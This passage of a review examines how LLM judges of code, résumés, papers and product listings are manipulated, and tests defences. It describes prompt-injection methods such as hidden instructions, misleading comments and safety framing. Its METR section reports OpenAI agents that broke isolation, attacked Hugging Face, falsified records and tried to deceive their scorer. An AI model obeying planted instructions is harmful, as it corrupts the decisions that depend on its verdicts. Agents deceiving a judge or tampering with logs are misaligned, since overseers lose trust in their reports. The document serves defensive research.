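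Governments are adopting these judges before the evidence is available. An entry from a US state government, published by NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, describes a tool that automatically scores vendors' proposals, including those for multimillion-dollar contracts. The entry lists empirical validation among the planned improvements. PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* anticipates successful legal challenges by losing bidders, which the later section on real use discusses.

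## Experiments on automated code review

A pull request is a proposed change to a software project. The contributor submits the changed lines with a title and description, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge the change into the code that users run. Researchers can often check a verdict on code by running it, which they can't do with a résumé.

### What an AI reviewer reads and how often projects use one

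An AI reviewer usually reads the changed lines along with text the contributor wrote about them. According to *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), the review tool PR-Agent puts the title, branch name and description into the same message as the code. CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer, also includes comments and the results of other scanning software. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* describes how Copilot also explores the rest of the project and reads linked discussions of the problem the change is meant to solve.

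By March 2026, Copilot was doing more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, and over 12,000 organisations ran it on every pull request. Often an AI agent had written the code too. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents, 8.8% of which had an AI review. The number with an AI review grew from under 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third. In 84% of cases, the same product had written and reviewed the code. One product can run on several models, so this doesn't show that a model was judging its own work.

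Most pull requests by agents get no recorded review. Among those in popular projects that did get one, 59% had only AI reviewers, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026). Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI reviews, sponsored the survey.

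Many of these reviews only advise a human maintainer, but that is changing. GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that administrators can count Copilot's approval towards the number of approvals a project requires, though the setting is off by default. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from the project's own maintainers, as InfoQ reported in *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

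### Telling a reviewer that the code is safe

In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's verdict on code depends on what the model is told about it. They took 247 files with a known vulnerability (a flaw an attacker could exploit) and 250 files in which developers had fixed one. Half of the fixes changed five lines or fewer, in files with a median length of 707 lines. Six models looked for vulnerabilities in all 497 files under five framings, for a total of 14,910 queries. One framing was neutral. The others suggested that the code might contain a flaw, asserted that it contained a particular type of flaw, suggested that it was secure, or asserted that it was free of a particular type of flaw.

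The table compares the neutral framing with the firm assertion of safety. A perfect reviewer would flag every vulnerable file and none of the fixed ones.

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral → "safe" | Fixed files flagged, neutral → "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97.2% → 3.6% | 96.8% → 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% → 8.5% | 68.4% → 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% → 53.8% | 95.2% → 49.2% |
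| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% → 75.5% | 95.7% → 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% → 79.4% | 92.8% → 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% → 88.8% | 88.0% → 71.2% |

Detection collapsed for GPT-4o mini but fell only 6.9 points for Claude Opus 4.5. Merely suggesting that the code was secure lowered detection by about 2 points or less for four of the models, but cut it to 74.1% for GPT-4o mini and 14.6% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suggesting or asserting a flaw made little difference to most models because they already flagged nearly everything.

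The high detection rates under neutral framing are weak evidence that the models could identify vulnerable files. GPT-4o mini flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files and 96.8% of the fixed ones, so its warnings were almost no help in telling them apart. The assertion of safety lowered both rates, and the gap between them widened for every model, by about 1 to 3 points for GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, and by about 10 to 19 points for the other three. The framing therefore made the models flag fewer files, but it did not make them worse at distinguishing vulnerable files from fixed ones. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises work by Shahriar and colleagues, who reached a similar conclusion after testing eight models with other cues, such as the name of the code's author.

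Alexopoulos and colleagues examined 240 flagged files from the fixed set and found that a quarter of the apparent false alarms pointed to a real defect other than the one the developers had fixed. For Claude Opus 4.5 the share was 57.5%, which would lower its false-alarm rate from 88% to about 37%, though that estimate comes from only 40 files. The most common mistakes were overlooking a safety check already in the code and making false claims about what the code did.

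### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

The researchers also read the explanation for every warning that correctly flagged a vulnerable file. Under neutral framing, between 46% (Claude Opus 4.5) and 71% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of these explanations described an unrelated problem instead of the actual vulnerability. Opus flagged 96% of the vulnerable files but identified the real flaw in about 52% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it in about 41%.

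These shares didn't fall when the prompt asserted that the code was safe. They were about 55% for Opus and 44% for Sonnet, so most of the warnings that disappeared had a wrong explanation. The assertion named a type of vulnerability, which may have helped the models work out where to look. GPT-4o mini correctly explained only 8 of the 247 vulnerabilities under this framing.

A warning with a wrong explanation can still keep dangerous code out, so losing the warning matters. But a maintainer who investigates the explanation will find nothing and may merge the change anyway, and a contributor who fixes the wrong problem leaves the real one in place. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) found that even when the total number of correct verdicts is the same, there can be a 2.5-fold difference in how many of the rejections identify the vulnerability and support it with evidence from the project.

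### Names and comments inside the code

That experiment put the framing in the model's instructions, which a contributor does not control. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested names and comments in the submission itself. They took 2,000 solutions to programming-contest problems in five languages, half of them correct, and made changes that did not affect what the programs did. Models from 2024 and early 2025 then judged whether each solution was correct.

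Judges were most lenient when a comment declared that the code was correct. On Python problems, adding this comment increased the share of wrong solutions accepted by Llama 3.1 70B from 16.5% to 41.9%, and by GPT-4o from 36.9% to 49.0%. Comments implying an expert author had a much smaller effect. Replacing meaningful variable names with long random ones also tended to make judges more lenient, even though people would probably find the code harder to read.

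Comments can also harm an honest contributor. When a comment misdescribed the task, GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java solutions fell from 86.5% to 59.8%. Outdated comments are common in real projects, so this could happen without anyone trying to mislead the judge.

Moon and colleagues instructed one judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write test cases before giving its verdict. This cut the average distortion on wrong solutions from 8.4 to 4.1 percentage points, but accuracy on the unaltered solutions fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

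*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) found similar sensitivity to changes in the judge's prompt when the code stayed the same. Adding distracting material to the prompt lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy at picking the better of two software tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. Cues that favoured one answer raised accuracy when that answer was right and lowered it when it was wrong, so a biased judge can look accurate if the cue favours the right answer.

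Newer models may be harder to mislead with code comments. *Trusting the Tool* cites a benchmark of 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models. But it also cites ALIBI, an adaptive attack that used comments to get vulnerable code past AI detectors. In the ALIBI work, separating unverifiable comments from the code protected the detectors better than telling them to distrust the comments.

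### Withholding descriptions and comments

Alexopoulos and colleagues then tested complete review tools. They prepared 33 changes, each of which would reintroduce a known vulnerability into one of 20 real projects, and ran them in isolated copies of those projects. Claude Code reviewed 17 of the changes and CodeRabbit 16. With neutral descriptions, Claude Code rejected all but one and CodeRabbit all but three. The experiment included no harmless changes, so it doesn't show how often the tools would have rejected those.

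Contestants who could retry against a private copy of the reviewer usually won approval, while fixed templates failed. Testing with fixed templates alone would therefore have made both tools look safe.

As a defence, the researchers removed different combinations of the contributor's description, commit message (a short note stored with the change) and code comments before the review. The table shows how many of the misleading pull requests still passed.

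| Withheld from the reviewer | Claude Code (of 17) | CodeRabbit (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
| Description and code comments | 1 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 3 |

The first row includes three cases with unclear verdicts. When all three kinds of text were withheld, the tools approved only the changes they had also approved with neutral descriptions. Claude Code's one remaining approval involved a vulnerability that affects only a set-up the project advises against. CodeRabbit's three resulted from a bug in the tool, and when the researchers simulated a fix, it rejected all three changes in each of five repeat reviews.

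The defence restored detection completely in this test, but withholding only the description helped CodeRabbit much less than it helped Claude Code. An operator who removes only the most obvious text could therefore overestimate how well the reviewer is protected. The misleading text was also written for reviewers that would read it, whereas a contributor who knew about the defence would have to mislead the reviewer through the code itself, including variable names, which remain visible.

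Withholding text also removes information that honest contributors provide. *LAURA* (2025), a method for generating review comments, gives the model the description of a change because it usually explains the change's purpose, scope and rationale, which can help the reviewer find problems. GitHub reports that linked discussions help Copilot notice code that looks reasonable in isolation but doesn't do what the project needs.

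It is unclear how much withholding text weakens reviews in practice. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) gave eight frontier models only the changed lines of 350 pull requests, and they found 15% to 31% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. More context did not reliably help, as all eight did better with a short prompt containing the changes and a summary than with a longer one that added details such as how the code runs. Alexopoulos and colleagues did not measure how withholding text affects the review of ordinary changes. A description matters most for judging whether a change meets its purpose, so a project could leave it out of a separate security review and include it in the rest.

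### Partial repairs and the cost of stronger reviews

Removing text does not help when the code itself misleads the reviewer. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* that reviewers can approve a partial repair, which fixes the problem they reported but leaves the code vulnerable. They then tested defences on 33 cases in which a reviewer running Claude Sonnet 5 had approved code that was still vulnerable. Each case allowed up to five rounds of review.

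| Review method | Cases caught (of 33) | Cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Default review | 0 | $12 |
| Default instructions with a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1 | 18 | $96 |
| Scan for known error patterns | 20 | $50 |
| Fresh inspection of the whole change in every round | 22 | $53 |
| Check that the cause of the vulnerability is gone | 23 | $52 |
| Run a supplied test of the vulnerability | 29 | $73 |

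Checking the cause caught 70% of the cases for about $1.58 each, compared with 36 cents for the default review. It caught more than the newer model did, at little more than half the cost. However, the default review scored zero only because the researchers had selected cases it missed and did not run it again. Verdicts vary between runs, so a second default review might have caught some of the cases, and part of each defence's success may be luck.

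All six review methods, including the stronger ones, approved every one of the developers' genuine fixes for the same 33 vulnerabilities, for a total of 198 reviews. With only 33 fixes per method, a method that wrongly rejects as many as 9% of good fixes could still have approved them all by chance. In the framing experiment, by contrast, models flagged most of the fixed files. Those models were older and searched a whole file for anything wrong, whereas the models here assessed a specific change and could run the code.

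### Why running a test is stronger evidence

Suppose a program should let visitors download files only from one public folder. A security test requests a file outside the folder and records whether the program sends it. If the program sends it, the code is vulnerable, regardless of the description or how many of the reviewer's complaints the contributor has addressed. The reviewer's verdict is only a model's prediction of the test result, and it may rely partly on text the contributor wrote.

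Tests can also be wrong, so Gong and colleagues accepted a test only if it exposed the flaw in the vulnerable version and the developers' fix blocked it. As a further check, a researcher assessed 66 pieces of code without knowing which were the genuine fixes. Two cases were uncertain, and 61 of the other 64 judgements matched the test results.

Even with the right test supplied, the reviewer missed four of the 33 cases. The causes included missing software, a test that covered only some routes or types of input, and a reviewer that replaced the supplied test with one for a different flaw. The default reviewer could also run code, but it had to decide what to test. The reviewer that checked for the cause of the vulnerability had the same difficulty, and in one case it tested the wrong security property and approved code that still crashed.

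The supplied tests also existed only because the vulnerabilities were already public. Projects can run such tests on every later change, which would catch the return of an old flaw. To test for a flaw that nobody has found yet, the reviewer still has to work out what could go wrong.

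## Records of judge manipulation in real use

Records from real use show that people try to manipulate automated judges and give a rough idea of how often, but they are weak evidence of whether the attempts succeed. In an experiment, researchers know which submissions contain a manipulation and can compare the judge's verdicts with and without it, but records from real use seldom allow that comparison.

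### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

The best measurement comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, a study by university researchers and staff at hireEZ, a recruitment software company. It covers 196,682 real résumés with personal details removed. Of these, 83,277 date from July 2024 to November 2025 and came from a product that matches applicants to jobs. The other 113,405 go back to July 2019 and came from several providers of applicant-tracking systems, which employers use to store and sort applications.

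The researchers looked for text that software can extract from a PDF but a reader can't see. Their main detector flags suspicious passages using simple rules about how text looks. A language model then classifies each passage as an attempt to influence screening or an accident, such as a leftover from a template. A second, slower detector compares an image of each page with the extracted text. The researchers ran both detectors on 62,029 résumés and checked samples by hand.

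| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Manipulation confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Main detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Second detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The researchers estimate from these checks that 86% of the main detector's flags are correct. They used that detector for the full count because it was much cheaper, and it flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

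They call this figure a conservative lower bound, but it may not be one. If 14% of the flags are wrong, the confirmed share is closer to 0.9%. In the sample above, the main detector raised about 110 false alarms and missed 41 cases that the second detector caught. But finding nothing in 100 unflagged résumés is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 3% among all unflagged résumés. The real share could therefore be slightly below 1% or several times higher.

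More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden qualifications or other job-related text but no instructions. Lists of skills were the most common, and some applicants had copied requirements from the job advertisement. The researchers call all of this prompt injection. Based on the paper's percentages, only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained prompt injection in the narrower sense of text that a judge treats as an instruction. All of those instructions were in ordinary language. The researchers found none of the optimised, often meaningless strings used in many laboratory attacks.

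Applicants were also hiding text in résumés before language-model judges existed. In the tracking-system data, the share of résumés with hidden text was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, when applicants were presumably trying to influence keyword searches. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching product's data, the share fell similarly, from about 1.5% to 1.0%, although the number of such résumés kept growing because more people applied.

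The researchers suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the decline, but they tested neither idea. Most of the cases involved hidden keywords, and publicity about hidden instructions would not obviously lead applicants to hide keywords.

No one knows whether the hidden text helped anyone. The résumés came with no record of who got an interview, and the researchers chose not to test the manipulations on working systems. Keywords, the most popular method, were the least effective of four manipulations in the laboratory test by Mu and colleagues, so they may not work well against a language model. The hireEZ team suggests they may work better on systems that sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education and then match keywords.

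The data also come from a single company, and the study did not establish whether the hidden qualifications were false. An applicant who hides a list of real skills misleads the employer about what the software reads, but not about their ability.

### Instructions hidden in research papers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, a public archive where scientists post work before peer review. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for similar wording and found 18 such papers. Fifteen contained short commands to praise the paper or recommend acceptance. The other three gave a detailed outline for the review, listing strengths to emphasise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Much of the wording was nearly identical, which suggests authors copied it from one another. Lin found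 no cases on four other preprint archives or in published papers.

One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the hidden text as a trap for "lazy reviewers" who use AI where a conference forbids it. Lin replies that a real trap would use a neutral instruction, or one that made the model write an obviously wrong review, such as a review of a different paper. In all 18 papers, the hidden text was instead an instruction that would benefit the authors. The wording doesn't prove what each author intended, and Lin allows that some may have copied it without much thought.

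*Publication Ethics*, from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), compares the practice to bribing a reviewer, which is misconduct by the author even though reviewers are not supposed to take bribes.

The organisers also found a handful of hidden prompts among papers they had already accepted for their 2025 conference. They let the papers stand because the conference was about a week away, but contacted the authors and reported them to the conference's board. This is better evidence that hidden prompts reach reviewers than the arXiv papers provide. It does not show that any reviewer gave those papers to a model, or that the papers would have been rejected without the prompts.

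### Disagreement over whether the instructions work

Tests of hidden instructions in papers have produced very different results. Lin cites 2024 work by Ye and colleagues in which injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) put wording from the real manuscripts into two rejected papers, but GPT-4o's average ratings barely changed, rising from 8.3 to 8.7 for one and staying at 8 for the other.

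Those ratings were already high, which left little room for an increase. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Simple hidden instructions produced acceptance rates of up to 100%, but many of the models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time without them, so a success rate near 100% can mean that the hidden text changed almost nothing.

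The results in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* allow a rough correction for this. Even without hidden text, Gemini 3 Flash scored papers too generously to be of much use as a judge. It gave 87% of the sampled ICLR 2025 papers at least 8 out of 10, although the conference had rejected about a quarter of the sample. The hidden instruction raised 63% of the papers it had scored below 8 to that level, or only about 8% of the whole sample. GPT-5.4 gave 4% of the papers at least 8 without hidden text, and the instruction raised 0.4% of the rest to that level.

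The effect of hidden prompts also depends on what the reviewer asks the model to do. Lin found that they had no effect when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) also told GPT-5 mini, their reviewer, to examine weaknesses closely, and gave it papers of known quality for comparison. Across 1,441 papers, general hidden instructions to be positive had only minor effects, but those aimed at particular parts of the review changed its ratings and list of weaknesses.

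GPT-5 mini was also fairly resistant in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, where a general instruction raised the scores of 10% to 20% of the papers it had rated below 8. The two studies share several researchers, so they are not fully independent, but their disagreement looks smaller after accounting for differences in model, instruction and starting score. The commands in the 18 arXiv papers would probably have had little effect on some reviewers' models and a large effect on others, and the papers' authors could not have known which model a reviewer would use.

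### Organisers who planted their own text

The clearest evidence that hidden text can affect real reviews comes from ICML 2026, where the organisers planted it themselves. Some reviewers had agreed not to use a language model, and *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked. They hid an instruction in every submitted PDF for any model that read it to include two phrases in the review, chosen at random from a list of 170,000. A reviewer who pasted the model's text into the review form would submit the phrases too.

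The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had promised not to use a model. They estimate the chance of having wrongly flagged even one review at 1 in 10,000. They rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers, who had to review in order to submit their own work.

In these cases, the hidden text in the paper passed through the reviewer's model into an official review, and the reviewer did not remove it. An author's instruction could have taken the same route. However, adding a harmless phrase is a smaller change than raising a score, and a model or reviewer might overlook an odd phrase but resist a request for praise. The result shows that authors can get instructions to reviewers' models, but it does not show how many bad papers they could get accepted.

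The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that the organisers of NeurIPS 2026 also put hidden instructions in papers to catch reviewers who had uploaded them to chatbots, which the conference forbids as a breach of confidentiality. Some scientists objected on social media.

### What conferences now forbid

Conference rules treat hidden text differently depending on its purpose. *Policies on Large Language Model Usage at ICLR 2026* classifies a hidden request for a positive review as attempted collusion. If the request works, the reviewer is also guilty, because reviewers are responsible for whatever their models write. ICLR generally allows AI assistance, but authors and reviewers must disclose it.

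ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* sets stricter penalties, under which one prompt injection can lead to the rejection of every paper by the same author, whether or not all the co-authors knew about it. According to the conference's 2026 reviewer instructions, ICML will screen papers with detectors. In February 2026, the organisers added that they would not penalise authors whose hidden prompts merely detect a reviewer's use of AI. This exemption does not cover the kind of hidden prompt found on arXiv.

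Journals are less consistent. Lin cites a survey of 100 leading medical journals in which 46% prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. When a journal gives no guidance, authors can't tell whether a model will read their paper, and reviewers may not know whether they are allowed to use one.

There is little public information on how often conferences enforce the rules against authors. In a retrospective on its 2026 review process, ICLR (2026) reports 19,525 valid submissions and 779 rejections for breaches of procedure or content rules. Its organisers mostly looked for reviews written by AI and for references to papers that don't exist. They give no count of hidden prompts, which could mean they found few, did not look systematically or chose not to publish the number.

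### A court filing and disputed contracts

Some people try to manipulate an automated judge when none is in use. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing Telling AI to Side With Them* (Koebler, 2026) describes a man who represented himself in a lawsuit against a medical group in Connecticut. In filings from late July 2026, he hid instructions telling any AI system to produce output that favoured his side. Someone working for the court noticed unusual white space and found the text.

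The judge, Walter Spader Jr., sanctioned him in August, even though the court does not use AI to process documents. Spader objected to the secrecy. The other side in a lawsuit must be able to see and answer whatever might influence the decision, and a hidden message prevents that. Spader compared it to an automated agent communicating secretly with a juror. He also praised honest uses of AI, which can help people put together a readable case when they can't afford a lawyer.

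The litigant told Koebler that the text was an "audit" of the court's systems. But an audit could have used an instruction that revealed an AI reader without favouring one party. The defence of hidden text as a trap for lazy reviewers has the same weakness.

In government procurement, suspicion tends to fall on the buyer. A losing bidder may believe that the agency used a language model to score proposals without disclosing it. PubKGroup expects some legal challenges to succeed, but bidders usually see the scores and perhaps some written reasons, not the software that helped produce them. An allegation of undisclosed AI use can therefore fail for lack of evidence before anyone examines whether the scoring was fair. Even a successful challenge would show only how the agency reached its decision, not that the winner manipulated a model.

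### Agents that tried to fool their scorer

The manipulators in the cases so far are known or presumed to be people. The hireEZ researchers did not examine whether an applicant or a writing tool had added the hidden text, so software could have added some of it. The best-documented case of AI agents themselves trying to deceive a judge comes from an internal OpenAI evaluation in July 2026.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. They were told that any other approach would fail. But the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, and many agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

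METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research also took part in the investigation.

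The agents could already produce the required data without doing the task. They held back because they expected an automated judge, probably a language model, to read the records of their work and reject any agent that had obtained the data improperly. They spent much of their joint effort on making a cheat look legitimate to this judge. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

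As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents were trying to deceive a judge that did not exist. They could have passed by submitting the data they had. The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents will work to deceive an automated judge, but it does not show how well a real one would have resisted them. The agents had not found a general way to get past the scorer by 13 July, when the investigated period ended.

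At least a fifth of the agents in METR's records showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. About 7% falsified some entries, though all the cases METR saw were small tests. Where agents explained this interest, their stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not a person.

These percentages don't apply to AI agents in general. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR mostly studied those that had used the main message board. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Their task was hacking, which includes looking for weaknesses. An agent writing a job application isn't asked to do that, and most such agents lack the tools to attack the system that judges them.

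The investigation also had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 very long records, some incomplete, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although that model had taken part in the incident. They caught several errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

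"Unasked" also needs qualification. No person is known to have told the agents to deceive the scorer, and their instructions forbade the shortcut. But on the message board they received requests from other agents, which they may have treated as instructions. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in some situations. This could explain why so many joined in, but not why the first agents started.

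### Planting text, polishing text and acting unasked

Authors most often use AI in submissions without trying to deceive the judge. NeurIPS organisers ran a detector on 969 papers submitted to the conference's 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. The detector classified every passage as containing AI-generated text in 273 of them (28%). AI may not have written every word of those papers, and the finding is not a sign of manipulation. ICML, for example, allows authors to use AI for writing as long as they take responsibility for the result.

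Like a job applicant, an author who polishes a paper with AI may still gain an unfair advantage if the judge prefers that model's style. But a rule against hidden text would not affect this advantage, and a penalty would make little sense when the author doesn't know which model will judge the paper, so correcting the judge is the better remedy.

Bans and penalties can deter people from hiding instructions, because hiding one is a deliberate choice. They work less well when an agent cheats on its own, because the person who deployed it may not know. Under ICML's rule, co-authors can lose their papers even if they knew nothing, which gives them a reason to check what their collaborators add. The same reasoning could apply to a writing agent. Such checks may be needed, since seller agents in simulated markets inflated their product claims without being told to exaggerate. Public records don't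 yet show how often agents do something similar in hiring and peer review.

### Cases nobody has detected

All these records leave out manipulations that stayed hidden. Lin could search only public papers, and only for known phrases. An author could put an instruction in the version sent to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper online, so Lin's count of 18 is a minimum, not an estimate of how common the practice is. The Connecticut case was discovered because one person noticed odd spacing. METR warns that sufficiently successful tampering might leave no trace in the records it examined.

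A larger gap in the records is manipulation in visible text. Searches for hidden text miss invented experience, exaggerated claims and a style chosen to suit the judge. In Mu and colleagues' experiment, invented experience raised an applicant's rating more often than keywords did. Hidden text, the kind of manipulation that researchers have measured best, may therefore be neither the most common nor the most effective.

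ICML's organisers planted the hidden instruction themselves, so they can estimate some of what they missed. Before the deadline, they found that most leading models followed it more than 80% of the time. If the rate were exactly 80%, the 795 detected reviews would imply about 1,000 reviews in which the reviewer gave the paper to a model and pasted in the result. The true number of rule-breaking reviews is probably higher, because reviewers could also edit the model's text, and the method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

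A better estimate for résumés would require checking more of them by hand. If reviewers examined 3,000 unflagged résumés instead of 100 and found no hidden text, the plausible share of missed cases would fall from about 3% to 0.1%. To find out whether hidden text works, an employer could run each flagged résumé through its own judge twice, once as submitted and once with the hidden text removed, and count how many applicants moved on or off the shortlist.

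## Tests of defences

A defence can look effective because nobody tried to get around it. A fair test needs an attacker that knows which defence is in place and adapts to it. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, an adaptive search was the most effective attack on four of five undefended judges. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 defences against prompt injection and similar manipulation. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

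The test also needs honest submissions, because a judge that rejects everything can't be manipulated but is useless. It should measure changes in outcomes. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, followed both rules when they tested a defence for product rankings. They put honest and manipulated listings through the same process and counted how many honest ones lost a place in the top three. They counted a manipulation as blocked only if it would otherwise have moved its product into the top three. Without that rule, the test could credit a defence with stopping attacks that would have changed nothing.

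### Filters and markers for résumés

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a résumé before the judge reads it. Filtering removes invisible characters, text that would not appear on the page, and wording that resembles an instruction. Separation puts the whole résumé between markers and, in the judge's own instructions, defines everything between them as material to assess, never as a command.

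The test used 104 invented résumés, 72 of which contained a planted instruction. Half of the instructions used well-known wording, and half were paraphrases meant to avoid the filters. An attack counted as successful if the screener followed the instruction, raised the score by more than 10 points out of 100, or moved the applicant into the top category.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
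| None | 100% |
| Remove instruction-like wording | 61.1% |
| Remove text that would not appear on the page | 33.3% |
| All three filters | 16.7% |
| Separation alone | 0% |
| Separation and filters | 0% |

The zeros are weak evidence for separation because the screener was a short program rather than a language model. Barach wrote it to obey instructions outside the markers and ignore those inside them, so separation was almost certain to work. Barach acknowledges this and expects a real model to respect the markers only partly. Markers did not help when Li and colleagues put them around submissions to a real model.

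The 16.7% result for filters also warrants caution because one person wrote the attacks, the filters and the screener. But it does show that a filter can miss instructions its designer did not list.

Barach's observation about hidden text depends less on the simulated screener. The detector missed only four planted instructions, all paraphrased and visible. It caught every hidden one because it treats any hidden text as suspicious. To avoid detection, an applicant would have to leave the instruction where a recruiter could see it, which would deter applicants only if a recruiter reads the résumé. None of the 32 clean résumés set off a false alarm, but with such a small sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9%. The software also cannot yet process PDF or Word files.

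### Comparing what people see with what software reads

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* describes two detectors that work on PDFs and tests them on real résumés. The main detector is rule-based, and the second compares an image of each page with the extracted text. An estimated 92.7% of the second detector's flags were correct, against 86% of the main detector's.

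The second detector took about 25 seconds and cost about 1.3 cents per résumé, while the main one took 1.4 seconds and cost a hundredth of a cent. The main detector wrongly flagged roughly one honest résumé in 550. Its false alarms included decorative text in the background colour, fragments of watermarks and unusual headers. The second detector sometimes reported that visible text was hidden.

The researchers also tried three general detectors of prompt injection on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had confirmed hidden text. PromptGuard found 5 of the 100 and PromptArmor found 7. DataSentinel found 87, but it also flagged more than nine in ten of the clean résumés. PromptGuard and PromptArmor look for commands, whereas most applicants who hid text had listed skills. The researchers chose the 100 from résumés that both of their own detectors had flagged, so the comparison can't show what those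 detectors miss.

These applicants were presumably not trying to evade these particular detectors, so this was a static test. An applicant who knew about the comparison could put false qualifications in ordinary visible text, which neither detector would flag.

### Detecting persuasive product listings

Yu and colleagues tested a defence that targets visible text. A language model scores each product listing on five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. If a listing uses one of these forcefully, the system moves it to the bottom of the ranking and records which device caused the flag, so the seller can appeal. Two simpler checks look for unnatural strings and inflated relevance.

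The researchers tested the system on 1,152 product listings and web passages with added text that software had optimised against the ranking model. It detected 89.6% of those with a step-by-step argument and 96.2% of those with an invented review, and flagged 1.2% of honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 manipulations that had moved their target into the top three.

On a smaller set of products, they compared it with two defences that alter every listing.

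| Defence | Successful manipulations blocked | Honest items pushed out of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase every listing | 98 of 105 | 4.0% |
| Cut every listing to 500 characters | 104 of 105 | 4.5% |
| Yu and colleagues' detector | 104 of 105 | 0.6% |

The detector was therefore much less harmful to honest sellers, but the manipulations were easy to spot because they were so long. A simple length limit caught 80% to 87% of them, with about as many false alarms as the detector. When the researchers shortened the manipulated listings to the length of honest ones, the limit did no better than chance. The shortened versions were weaker, reaching the top three 17.5% to 19% of the time instead of 51%, but the detector barely reduced those rates, to between 15% and 19%.

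The detector also missed manipulations that contain no argument. One type listed every conceivable user and setting for a product. The detector caught it in only 1 of 120 cases, although the list improved the product's rank in 17.5% of them. In another test, other kinds of rewriting, such as adding invented sources and statistics, produced 51 successful manipulations. The detector blocked 10 of these, and paraphrasing blocked 35.

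Nobody has yet tested the system against a seller who knows its five criteria. The same model, GPT-4o mini, ranked the products, wrote the manipulations and served as the detector, which may have made the manipulations easier to recognise. One of the researchers is affiliated with TopCited.ai, a company that already uses the system.

### Re-tokenisation, detectors and better instructions

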